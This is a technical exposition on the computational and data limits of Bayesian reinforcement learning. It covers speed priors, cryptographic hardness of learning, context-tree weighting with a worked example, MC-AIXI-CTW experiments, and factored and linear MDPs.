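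Until the agent enters one of the two final states, it sees only which switch comes next. Its policy therefore amounts to a fixed setting of the switches, and its probability of success is the share of the m conditions this setting meets. If some setting meets all of them, the best policy always succeeds. Otherwise, every policy fails with probability at least 1/m. A fast planner with an error below 1/m would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

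Kosoy states in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the hardness holds even for a small number of hypotheses. "Small" has to mean a number that grows moderately with the size of the problem, because a small fixed number of deterministic hypotheses is manageable. Each observation is either consistent with a deterministic hypothesis or rules it out, so ten hypotheses allow at most 1,024 sets of remaining hypotheses. A planner can treat each combination of a state and a set of remaining hypotheses as one state of a larger MDP. With 100 hypotheses, there can be about 10^30 sets.

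Brunskill, in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, reports that for many problems with a finite set of possible worlds, a computer can find the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently, and that this policy can earn substantially more reward than a standard learner. This is consistent with NP-hardness results, because they concern the worst case and many particular problems may still be easy. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* presents a fast algorithm that comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. Its guarantee allows mistakes before then, and a single mistake that leads into a trap can do permanent damage.

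### No preference for simple worlds

The usual prior for a small MDP treats each row of the transition table as a separate unknown. In a corridor of 1,000 cells where "right" always moves the agent one cell to the right, a person who had walked through 500 cells would be confident about what "right" does in the next one. An agent with a uniform prior over transition probabilities would still assign the same probability to each of the 1,000 cells coming next, because it has never tried "right" in this cell.

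Since the posterior sampling bound holds for any prior, the agent could use one that favours simple rules without losing the guarantee. The agent might then learn much faster in practice, but the bound would not improve. A bound that reflected the faster learning would depend on the prior's entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a hypothesis drawn from it. A uniform prior over the deterministic transition tables with 1,000 states and four actions has an entropy of about 40,000 bits, while a prior concentrated on short rules can have far less.

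*Entropic Regret I* derives a bound of this kind for deterministic MDPs. The proof shows that an episode with high expected regret also yields a lot of information. The agent cannot gain more information in total than the entropy of the prior, so it cannot keep losing reward indefinitely. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had already proved a regret bound for bandits that grows with the square root of the entropy, so reducing the entropy a hundredfold reduces the bound tenfold.

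A simplicity prior saves data but requires more computation. If each row is a separate unknown, computing the posterior takes little more than counting. Under a simplicity prior, an observation in one cell changes the probabilities of rules that apply to the whole corridor, and there are about 10^30 rules of up to 100 bits. Posterior sampling is fast when the prior is an explicit list of MDPs, but this does not help when the list is that long.

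### Too few states for the real world

In the earlier example of twenty objects with 10^20 joint states, visiting every state once would take about three million years at a million steps per second, and estimating the transition probabilities reliably requires many visits to each. Each additional object of the same kind multiplies the number of states by ten, and a kitchen contains far more than twenty objects.

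If the agent groups many real situations into one state and learns a small MDP as a rough model, the real world lies outside its hypothesis class and the regret bounds no longer apply. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses bandits to show how badly a policy with low regret within the class can perform outside it. Suppose one action is always better than the other, whatever the agent observes. A policy takes the worse action as long as its observations alternate strictly between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, after about two steps on average when the observations are fair coin flips, so the policy has very low regret throughout the class. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the policy takes the worse action forever.

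An MDP with a few states can represent an alternating pattern, so including such MDPs in the class removes this failure. The same exposition gives a sequence on which finite-state environments still fail. It marks the numbers not divisible by any square greater than 1. No finite-state environment can generate this sequence, but a short program can.

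## Programs with a time limit

The Solomonoff prior becomes computable if we cap the running time of its programs or give slow programs less weight. Either change sacrifices little richness, because an agent usually cannot plan with a hypothesis that it has no time to simulate. However, predicting with such a prior still takes far more computation than is feasible, partly because there are so many programs. In addition, if secure encryption is possible, no fast algorithm can match exact Bayesian prediction under such a prior.

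### Running time counted in bits

Leonid Levin's Kt complexity combines the length of a program and its running time in one number. For a string x,

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t(p, x)),

where the minimum is over the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. One more bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps costs about 120, and so does a 110-bit program that runs for a thousand.

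This exchange rate comes from searching through programs in phases. Phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, which takes about i · 2^i steps in total. A string x first appears in phase ⌈Kt(x)⌉, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time the search needs to find x. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* uses a variant of this search to compute all computable universes side by side, each as quickly as its fastest program would alone, apart from a constant factor. That factor is enormous, because a 100-bit program receives less than one step in every 10^30.

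Jürgen Schmidhuber based a prior on this search and called it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a close relative and prove the first general bounds on the errors and running times of both. Up to a constant factor, the two priors are

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x) and S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where S_Fast is Schmidhuber's version and each sum runs over the programs that print x. S_Kt is the Solomonoff prior with each program's weight divided by its running time. It gives a total probability of at most one in a million to all the strings that no program can print within a million steps.

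The time penalty adds little to the data a learner needs. As with the Solomonoff prior, each wrong guess at least halves the probability of the string so far. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence. The probability of those symbols under S_Kt is then at least 2^(−100)/n², so the learner makes at most 100 + 2 log₂ n mistakes, or about 140 in the first million symbols. Over the same million symbols, the bound is 100 for the Solomonoff prior and about 240 for S_Fast.

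For any random source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues prove that the expected loss of S_Kt over n steps exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most order √(n log n). The proof does not carry over to S_Fast, which counts program length twice. On the machines in question, the coin flips behind a random source are part of the program, so the double counting squares the tiny probability of each random outcome. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no comparable guarantee, but leave the question open.

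| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Sources with a proven error bound | Deterministic, polynomial time | Deterministic or random, polynomial time |
| Time to approximate the prior, worst case | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence that some polynomial-time program prints | Polynomial | Exponential |

No polynomial-time algorithm approximates either prior on all strings. If one did, Putnam's construction would give a sequence that the algorithm predicts wrongly at every step. That sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, so the error bound would allow only logarithmically many mistakes on it, a contradiction.

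The one polynomial entry in the table is polynomial only if the program p behind the sequence is held fixed. The proof multiplies the running time by 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. This factor is exponential in the program's description length, whereas Kosoy wants time polynomial in that length.

### The cost of enumeration

These methods all go through the programs one by one. There are about 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. A machine that ran 10^18 programs a second would need about 80,000 years to run each of them once, and every additional bit would double that time.

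Enumeration is feasible only if the programs are extremely short. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 result by Vovk in which the time limit is a fixed polynomial and the permitted description length grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. A polynomial-time predictor can then learn every source within those limits. But if the permitted length is log₂ n bits after n observations, a million observations allow only about 20 bits, and the predictor can't consider a 100-bit source until it has seen 2^100 observations. The data it needs therefore grows exponentially with description length, while the data the Solomonoff prior needs grows only linearly.

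A time limit causes further problems when the learner has to act. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) reports that time-limited versions of the Solomonoff prior are suitable for prediction but fail when they replace the prior in AIXI. Hutter's alternative, AIXItl, limits the policies instead. It considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action, and each program must output an estimate of its future reward along with its chosen action.

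1. Before its first action, it generates every string of a chosen length and checks whether the string is a formal proof that some program never overstates its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior.
2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof, discards those longer than l bits, and interrupts any program that exceeds t steps.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history and takes the action of the program that states the highest reward.

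The proofs prevent a program from being selected because it overstates its reward. AIXItl's stated reward is at least as high as that of any other program that meets the limits and has a proof, but AIXItl excludes good programs whose accuracy has no short proof. Each action takes time proportional to 2^l · t, so with l = 100 the machine above would spend at least 80,000 years on every action. The search for proofs takes an additional 10^307 or so operations if the proofs are 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text.

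Hutter regarded AIXItl as a reduction of artificial intelligence to computational questions, and expected it to be very difficult to remove the factor 2^l without losing universality. Ideally, an agent limited to t steps per action would do at least as well as every other agent with that limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later account, warns that such an agent may not exist, just as no probability distribution computable within a time limit dominates all the others.

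### Pseudorandom generators

A problem with many candidates is not necessarily hard. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest route between two cities without checking every one. An algorithm might likewise do Bayesian inference over short programs without running them all. Putnam's argument does not rule this out if the learner has more time than its sources, but in that case there is an obstacle from cryptography.

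A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. Suppose a generator takes 1,000 bits to describe and stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Each seed then gives a 1,128-bit hypothesis that runs well within any reasonable time limit.

An exact Bayesian learner detects the generator quickly. Suppose the learner starts out nearly certain that the bits are coin flips. The program with the true seed predicts every bit with certainty, while the coin-flip hypothesis gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so every bit doubles the odds in favour of the program. The odds are even after about 1,128 bits and a million to one 20 bits later. By the usual halving argument, the learner makes at most 1,128 mistakes in the million bits.

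A polynomial-time algorithm that predicted this well would break the generator. We could run it on any million-bit string and count its mistakes. About 1,000 mistakes would indicate the generator's output, and about 500,000 would indicate a random string, since every predictor is wrong about half the time on random bits. By definition, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the generator's output from random bits. Even 51% accuracy would be enough to break the generator, because a predictor almost never reaches 51% on a million random bits.

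Dividing a program's weight by its running time does not help. For a program that takes 10^12 steps, this raises the bound on the Bayesian learner's mistakes by only 40, so an efficient learner that matched S_Kt would also break the generator. This is consistent with S_Fast running in polynomial time on fast sequences, because the factor of 2^(2|p|) in its running time allows more than enough time to try every seed.

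In this example, the learner has plenty of data and planning is trivial. If an agent earns a coin for each correct guess, its best policy for any given seed is to run the generator and announce the next bit. The example meets Kosoy's third requirement but not the fourth, because a fast learner that does not know the seed earns about half a coin less per step than that policy. If pseudorandom generators exist, the fourth requirement is therefore strictly stronger than the third, as Kosoy suspected.

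### Learning as code-breaking

The same obstacle arises when a learner sees labelled examples instead of a sequence. In 1986 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, even after many queries. The construction needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but that no fast algorithm can invert except with negligible probability. One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators exist.

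Kearns and Valiant state in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that, as a consequence, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all logical circuits up to a certain polynomial size if one-way functions exist. Learning here means seeing examples drawn from an unknown distribution and finding a rule that is nearly always right on new examples from it.

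Circuits are a powerful class, and Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are still hard to learn. They treated an eavesdropper, Eve, as the learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages and keeps a secret that lets her decrypt them. Eve can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each encrypted message, paired with the original, is an example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from examples, she could read everyone's messages to Alice. Yet the function is simple, because anyone with Alice's secret can compute it with a small circuit.

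Kearns and Valiant refined such functions to prove that three much weaker classes are hard to learn: logical formulae, finite automata and threshold circuits of constant depth, which are a simplified form of neural network. A polynomial-time learner for any of them, even one slightly better than guessing, could break the RSA cryptosystem and factor certain large numbers. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, like a small MDP, but here the learner sees only the input and the final answer, whereas the agent in a small MDP sees every state it passes through.

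The cryptographic hardness results apply whatever form the learner's hypotheses take, provided a computer can evaluate them quickly. By contrast, some learning problems are NP-hard only because the answer must have a particular form. For instance, it is NP-hard to learn logical formulae made of two "and" clauses joined by "or" if the learner's answer must have that form too, but a polynomial-time method exists if it may use another. The cryptographic results are worst-case results, so a learner may do well on most formulae or automata and still fail on the ones that contain a cipher.

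### Prediction in a world without cryptography

Without pseudorandomness, a task called universal extrapolation becomes easy. In this task, a polynomial-time machine turns random bits into a string, and an algorithm that sees the beginning of the string has to sample a continuation with the correct probabilities. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that this is feasible for all such machines if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If the machine is a universal machine with a time limit, the task amounts to Bayesian prediction under a time-limited Solomonoff prior.

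Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a related equivalence for the quantity behind that prior, the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x). This is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike Levin's Kt, it has no penalty for running time below the limit. One-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that every fast algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least some fixed inverse-polynomial share of n-bit strings. The result holds for any polynomial time limit at least slightly above the length of the string.

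One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of K^t. The function takes a program of ℓ bits, runs it for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the output. Inverting it on a length ℓ and a string z means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t steps. An algorithm that could usually do this could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first ℓ that succeeded would be K^t(z). So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

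For the other half, an algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would detect pseudorandom strings, because their complexity is far below their length, but one that is only usually right might miss them. A generator that stretches 128 bits to 1,000 produces at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings, so an algorithm could be wrong on all of them with almost no effect on its error rate. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and spreads its outputs widely. These outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that an algorithm with few errors overall must be right on many of them.

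Liu and Pass show that any fast algorithm for estimating K^t would break one-way functions if its success rate were even slightly better than that of a trivial guess. For 1,000-bit strings, the guess "about 1,000" is within roughly 20 bits of K^t for all but one string in a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. The only difficulty is recognizing the few strings that look random but are not.

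In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) construct a predictor that works for every source with a short, fast program. They assume a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any string x of length n and any time limit t, returns a number that is at least K(x) and at most K^t(x) + O(log n). Such an algorithm would return a low number for pseudorandom strings and a high one for nearly all random strings, so it could exist only if pseudorandom generators do not exist.

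Under this assumption, the predictor's guess for the next symbol has a distribution within ε of the true one in all but a fraction δ of cases. For a source with an s-bit description, it needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) rounds. With s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million rounds, up to a constant factor. The amount of data needed is therefore proportional to description length, as it is for the Solomonoff prior.

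The main difficulty is computational depth, which is the extra description length that a string needs when there is a time limit. The result of a long calculation can be deep, because its short program is slow and any fast program for it may be long. The earlier extrapolation method takes time exponential in the depth of its input. Hirahara and Nanashima instead divide the history into blocks. Their predictor extrapolates only the current block, and a candidate program can use all the earlier blocks as data without their counting toward its length. The total depth of the history is at most about s, so if there are more than s/log t blocks, each adds depth of at most order log t on average, and time exponential in log t is polynomial in t.

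The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ), so for a fixed δ it is polynomial in t. With δ = 0.1, t^(1/δ) is t^10, or 10^60 for a source that runs for a million steps. Hirahara and Nanashima trace the exponent to one averaging step in the proof, and note that a better argument there would make the whole algorithm polynomial.

### What the average case leaves open

Whether exact prediction under a time-limited Solomonoff prior is feasible thus depends on whether cryptography is possible. If one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can match the Bayesian predictor on every short, fast source. If they do not, fast prediction is possible on average. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. But widely used ciphers have withstood decades of attack, so exact prediction is probably infeasible.

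Even if cryptography were impossible, success on average would be a weak guarantee. Suppose an algorithm is allowed to fail on sources with a total prior probability of one in a million. Any source described in more than about 20 bits has less prior probability than that, so the algorithm may fail on it completely. To guarantee success on a particular 100-bit source, the permitted failure rate would have to be below 2^(−100). If the running time grows in proportion to one over the failure rate, as is typical of average-case algorithms, the algorithm would then take about as long as enumeration.

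The predictor of Hirahara and Nanashima avoids this problem, but it relies on a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. Their assumption is equivalent to the existence of an algorithm for time-bounded complexity that is never wrong, though it may occasionally answer "don't know". The absence of one-way functions gives us only an algorithm that is usually right. Liu and Pass illustrate the difference with the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any setting of a group of switches meets a list of conditions. If there are 1,000 times as many random conditions as switches, almost certainly no setting meets them all, so an algorithm that always answers "impossible" is nearly always right. No one knows whether a fast algorithm can solve most of these cases without ever giving a wrong answer. As of 2020, it was also unknown whether a usually correct algorithm for time-bounded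 complexity could be turned into the kind that Hirahara and Nanashima need. So even if encryption is impossible, there may be short, fast sources that no fast learner can predict.

These results also cover only prediction. Hirahara and Nanashima extend theirs to a learner that chooses an action in each round and incurs a loss that depends on the outcome, but its actions don't affect later data. An agent whose actions change the world would still have to plan, and may face further hardness specific to reinforcement learning.

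If cryptography is possible, a designer can still keep the large class of programs and accept less than exact Bayesian performance. Kosoy has conjectured that a weaker guarantee is feasible for a time-limited Solomonoff prior if the guarantee allows for random secrets such as seeds. Alternatively, the designer can choose a smaller class that excludes hidden pseudorandom generators. This class may have to be very small, since Kearns and Valiant's results show that even logical formulae and finite automata are too large a class for a learner that must succeed on every member.

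## Mixtures over context trees

A designer can avoid the hardness results for short programs by choosing hypotheses with no hidden parts. In a context tree, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols, all of which the learner has seen. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, showed how to do exact Bayesian inference over all context trees up to a chosen depth. They developed the method for data compression, which requires good predictions. It sums over far more hypotheses than any computer could list but needs only a few arithmetic operations for each new symbol.

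### Trees and their prior

A context tree predicts the next bit of a binary string by checking the most recent bits, starting with the last. The result of each check leads either to a check on the preceding bit or to a leaf, which holds a probability that the next bit is a 1. In an example from Willems and colleagues, this probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00.

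The designer fixes a maximum depth D and defines the prior over trees by coin flips. The first flip decides whether the root is a leaf or splits into two branches. Every new node above depth D gets its own flip, and nodes at depth D are always leaves. Each flip halves the tree's prior probability. With D = 3, the example tree has two splits and three leaves, which take five flips, so its prior probability is 1/32. Larger trees take more flips, so the prior favours simple ones.

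A tree of depth at most D is either a single leaf or a pair of trees of depth at most D − 1. The number of such trees is therefore the square of the number for D − 1, plus one, which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for D = 0 to 5. For D = 20, the number has more than 185,000 digits.

The learner does not know the probabilities at the leaves either. After seeing *a* zeros and *b* ones in a context, it predicts a one next with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). This rule is exact Bayesian inference under a standard prior over the unknown probability. Multiplying the probabilities the rule assigns to each successive bit in that context gives P_e(a, b), the probability of all those bits together.

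### The sum over all trees

The algorithm keeps a full tree of depth D and stores the counts of zeros and ones at every node, not just at the leaves. It also gives each node *s* a weighted probability P_w(s). At depth D, this equals P_e. At every other node,

P_w(s) = ½ · P_e(s) + ½ · P_w(0s) · P_w(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two nodes that look one bit further back. The two halves correspond to the two outcomes of the coin flip. At the root, P_w is the probability of the whole string, summed over all trees and weighted by the prior.

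Each new bit changes only the nodes whose contexts match the most recent bits, one at each depth from 0 to D. With D = 5, the algorithm needs to update only 6 of the 63 nodes to update the mixture over all 458,330 trees.

We can do this by hand for D = 2 with the string 010101, using the first two bits only as context. The table shows the values after each of the other four bits.

| New bit | Two bits before it | P_e at the root | P_w, last bit 0 | P_w, last bit 1 | P_w at the root |
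|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 01 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 0 | 01 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 10 | 3/128 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 21/256 |

The final 1 follows a 0, so it leaves the node for "last bit 1" unchanged. The node for "last bit 0" now has counts of two ones and no zeros, which gives P_e = ½ · ¾ = 3/8. Its P_w is also 3/8, because every 0 followed a 1, so looking further back makes no difference. At the root, the recursion gives ½ · 3/128 + ½ · 3/8 · 3/8 = 21/256.

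Listing the five possible trees gives the same result. The single leaf has prior probability 1/2 and gives the data probability 3/128, while the other four trees each have prior probability 1/8 and give the data probability 9/64. The posterior probability of the single leaf falls from 1/2 to 1/7. To predict the next bit, the algorithm appends a 0 to the data, recomputes the probability at the root as 33/512, and divides by 21/256. This gives a 0 probability 11/14, or about 79%.

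### Why the sum is tractable

Each tree of depth at most 5 that splits at the root is a pair of subtrees of depth at most 4, so there are 677 · 677 such trees. The coin flips in one subtree are independent of those in the other, so the prior probability of a pair is the product of the prior probabilities of its subtrees. The probability of the data is also a product, with one factor for each subtree, because each bit belongs to only one of them. By the distributive law, the sum over all pairs therefore equals the sum over the left subtrees times the sum over the right subtrees. The same step works at every level below.

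The same shortcut works for any prior that factorises along the tree in this way. *bacontrees* (2026) describes a software package for context trees that lets the user choose a weight for each node and treats the coin-flip prior as a special case. A prior that gives all 677 trees of depth at most 4 the same probability also works. Willems and colleagues obtain it by making the root a leaf with probability 1/677 and nodes at depths 1, 2 and 3 leaves with probabilities 1/26, 1/5 and 1/2. *The Bayesian Context Trees State Space Model for time series modelling* (2023) uses the same recursion but puts a separate model of a real-valued time series at each leaf instead of simple probabilities.

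The shortcut does not extend far beyond such trees. For three larger classes of models, which Willems and colleagues introduced in 1996, each prediction takes time exponential in D.

### How much data the method needs

A predictor that gives a string probability P can compress it to about −log₂ P bits. Willems and colleagues compare their method with a compressor that already knows the best tree and its probabilities. If this tree has *k* leaves and takes Γ coin flips, then on any string of T bits, with T at least *k*, their method uses fewer than

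Γ + (k/2) · log₂(T/k) + k + 2

extra bits. The first term is the cost of not knowing the tree. The middle two are the cost of not knowing the *k* probabilities, and grow only logarithmically with T. The last is a rounding cost of at most 2 bits, which matters for compression but not for prediction. The bound holds for every string, not just on average, and it achieves a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984.

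With a million bits of data, the total is about 38 bits for the three-leaf example and about 8,000 bits for a tree with 1,000 leaves above the maximum depth. The amount of data needed thus grows roughly in proportion to the length of the tree's description, much as it grows with program length under the Solomonoff prior.

Averaging over all trees is also safer than picking the most probable one. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) compare the two approaches for general countable classes in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*. If the true hypothesis has prior weight *w*, the total error of the average is at most ln(1/w), whereas their bound for the single most probable hypothesis is 21/w. For a weight of 2^(−20), the bound is about 14 for the average and about 22 million for the single hypothesis. The second bound is often pessimistic, but in some examples the error does grow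 in proportion to 1/w.

### An agent built on context trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) used this method to build an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced AIXI's Solomonoff mixture over programs with a mixture over context trees. The agent encodes its history as a string of bits, and the trees use the action bits as context but do not predict them. Each bit of the observation and reward has its own set of trees, so the agent can learn different patterns for different parts of what it sees. The time to process each step does not grow with the length of the history.

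This agent does exact inference but only approximate planning, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the planning horizon. It simulates only a sample of these futures, each in four stages.

1. Starting from the present, it moves through the futures it has already explored. It chooses actions with a high average reward so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and draws the observations and rewards from the mixture.
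2. When it reaches a new situation, it adds that situation to its record.
3. It continues with random actions up to the horizon.
4. It uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

The estimates converge to the exact values as the number of simulations grows. In the experiments, the agent looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead. That is usually too short for planning to capture the benefits of exploration, so Veness and colleagues added random exploratory actions.

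The table shows how much experience the agent needed to perform near-optimally on each of eight small tasks, and how many futures it then simulated before each action.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action |
|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze, uninformative observations | 5,000 | 250 |
| Cheese maze, similar-looking cells | 2,500 | 500 |
| Tiger: find the safe door by listening | 25,000 | 25,000 |
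| Extended tiger: also stand up first | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid, uninformative observations | 25,000 | 500 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 |

MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two rival agents, Active-LZ and U-Tree, on every task. Active-LZ, which learns with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, needed much more experience. U-Tree, which uses statistical tests to grow a single tree, did well on most tasks, but the tests took so long that it could not run for as many steps. MC-AIXI-CTW still used five million steps on a game with three cards, which is a lot of experience for such a small game.

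These tasks tested the agent's learning more than its planning. When Veness and colleagues tried a simpler planner, which compares only the possible first actions and then continues at random, the reward hardly changed on most tasks. The exception was the extended tiger task, where the average reward per step fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that task, the agent can hear the tiger only while seated but has to stand up before it can open a door.

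The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, most of them hidden from the agent. MC-AIXI-CTW learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Each step of the game takes 26 bits to record, so the agent's 96-bit context covered fewer than four steps.

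The theoretical argument for near-optimal behaviour applies only to environments with bounded memory and no traps. It also assumes that the agent plans over its whole remaining life, which requires more computation than the real agent can perform. Veness and colleagues describe the argument as not completely rigorous.

### What context trees leave out

Context trees handle long-range dependence poorly. Suppose each bit repeats the bit 20 places earlier nine times out of ten. A short program can express this rule, but a context tree has to branch on the 19 bits in between before it reaches the one that matters. It therefore needs 2^20 leaves, about a million, and has to learn the same probability separately at each. In text, 20 bits is only two and a half bytes, as *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) notes of its own depth-20 trees. A later version of the algorithm has no depth limit, and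 its compression approaches the best possible for any source with stable statistics as the sequence grows, but it still needs about a million leaves for this rule.

Context trees are also bad at counting. Suppose an agent can press a button that toggles a lamp in a closed box, or open the box and look. Once the last look has passed out of the tree's context, no tree can determine whether the lamp is on. Even before then, the tree may need separate leaves for many sequences of presses. A two-state automaton can keep track of the lamp forever.

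A context tree also cannot reuse in one branch what it has learned in another, so it has to learn a pattern twice if the pattern follows both a 0 and a 1. This limitation comes directly from the factorisation. If two leaves shared an unknown probability, the data in one branch would affect predictions in the other, and the sum over pairs of subtrees would no longer split into a product.

### Later agents

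A 2022 extension enriches the class by replacing the recent bits that the tree checks with any fixed list of D yes-or-no questions about the history. It still computes the exact mixture in time proportional to D. If the first question is whether the bit 20 places back was a one, the rule above needs only two leaves. But the agent has to select the questions at the start, and they stay fixed after that.

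*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent whose human operator can add new models while it runs. A new model enters the mixture with the weight it would have if it had predicted the past as well as the mixture did, so it is not at a disadvantage for joining late. When the mixture is full, the agent drops older models. Yang-Zhao and colleagues report that the agent adapts quickly to useful additions, including in simulations of epidemic control. However, much of the added richness comes from the operator rather than the prior.

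*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes planning. Its agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps after each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. Kim and Lee report that a version based on context trees outperforms MC-AIXI-CTW when computing time is limited.

They also prove that AIQI's behaviour becomes nearly optimal in the limit, but only compared with the best policy from the agent's current situation, so harm from traps it has already entered does not count. The proof requires the hypothesis class to contain the true distribution of the agent's future rewards. A class of context trees of limited depth will not usually contain this distribution, because the rewards depend on the agent's policy, which depends on everything it has learned.

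## Large Markov decision processes with few parameters

Context trees and tables of states have to learn the same pattern separately in every branch or state. Learning theory's main remedy is to allow an enormous state space but require that a few parameters govern it, so that experience in one state carries over to others. Factored and linear MDPs, the best-known classes of this kind, need little data compared with a full table. Computation is the harder problem, and for several related classes there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

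### Factored MDPs

In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of them. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a production line in which each machine can influence only its direct neighbours in a single time step. The probability of the next state is the product of one factor per variable, and each factor has its own small table.

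The earlier world of twenty objects with ten conditions each shows how much this saves. Suppose the objects form a ring and the agent has four actions. Each object's next condition depends on the action and on the current conditions of the object and its two neighbours.

| | Factored | Full table |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 20 × 4 × 10³ = 80,000 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Independent probabilities per row | 9 | about 10^20 |
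| Total | 720,000 | about 4 × 10^40 |

The agent also fills the small tables faster. Each step adds an observation to one row of each object's table, and that row comes up again whenever the object and its neighbours are in the same conditions, regardless of the state of the other seventeen objects.

Osband and Van Roy adapt posterior sampling and UCRL2 to this setting. With m variables, K values per variable and J rows per small table, both algorithms have regret of order

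Ξ · m · √(J · K · T),

up to logarithms, where Ξ is the expected span for posterior sampling and the diameter for the optimistic algorithm. If Ξ is 20 in the ring of objects, the average regret per step falls below 0.1 after about 640 billion steps, or a week at a million steps per second. The UCRL2 bound for the full table would require more than 10^45 steps.

Both algorithms must be given the graph that shows which variables influence which, and a planner that finds a near-optimal policy for any factored MDP. Osband and Van Roy acknowledge that planning may take exponential time in the worst case, and present their result as a reduction of learning to planning.

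### Linear MDPs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a class in which planning is also feasible. In a linear MDP, every action a in every state x has a known list of d numbers, its features φ₁(x, a) to φ_d(x, a). The probability of moving to state x′ is

P(x′ | x, a) = φ₁(x, a) · μ₁(x′) + … + φ_d(x, a) · μ_d(x′),

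where the functions μ₁ to μ_d are unknown. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the same features, with unknown weights.

In the simplest case, the features are probabilities that sum to 1. We can then picture d urns of slips, each slip labeled with a state. An action draws the next state from one of the urns, and the features are the probabilities of drawing from each urn. The agent knows these probabilities but not what the urns contain.

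There may be infinitely many slips, so the agent cannot learn the contents of the urns. But to evaluate an action, it needs only the average value of the slips in each urn. The value of any action under any policy is therefore a weighted sum of its d features, and the agent only has to estimate the d weights. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, estimates them before each episode of H steps, working backwards from the last step.

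1. For each past episode, it adds the reward received at this step to the highest estimated value of any action in the state that followed.
2. It uses least squares to find the d weights with which the features best predict these totals.
3. It adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to the predicted value of each action, where n is the effective number of past observations with similar features.
4. Once it has weights for every step, it plays the episode and always takes the action with the highest value.

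The bonus serves the same purpose as the optimism of UCRL2. The regret over T steps is of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithms. With ten features and episodes of 20 steps, the average regret falls below 0.1 after about 800 million steps, whether the world has a thousand states or 10^20. With four actions, the computation takes on the order of 10^19 operations in total, which is feasible. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) presents a later algorithm, also efficient, whose regret has the best possible order, up to logarithms.

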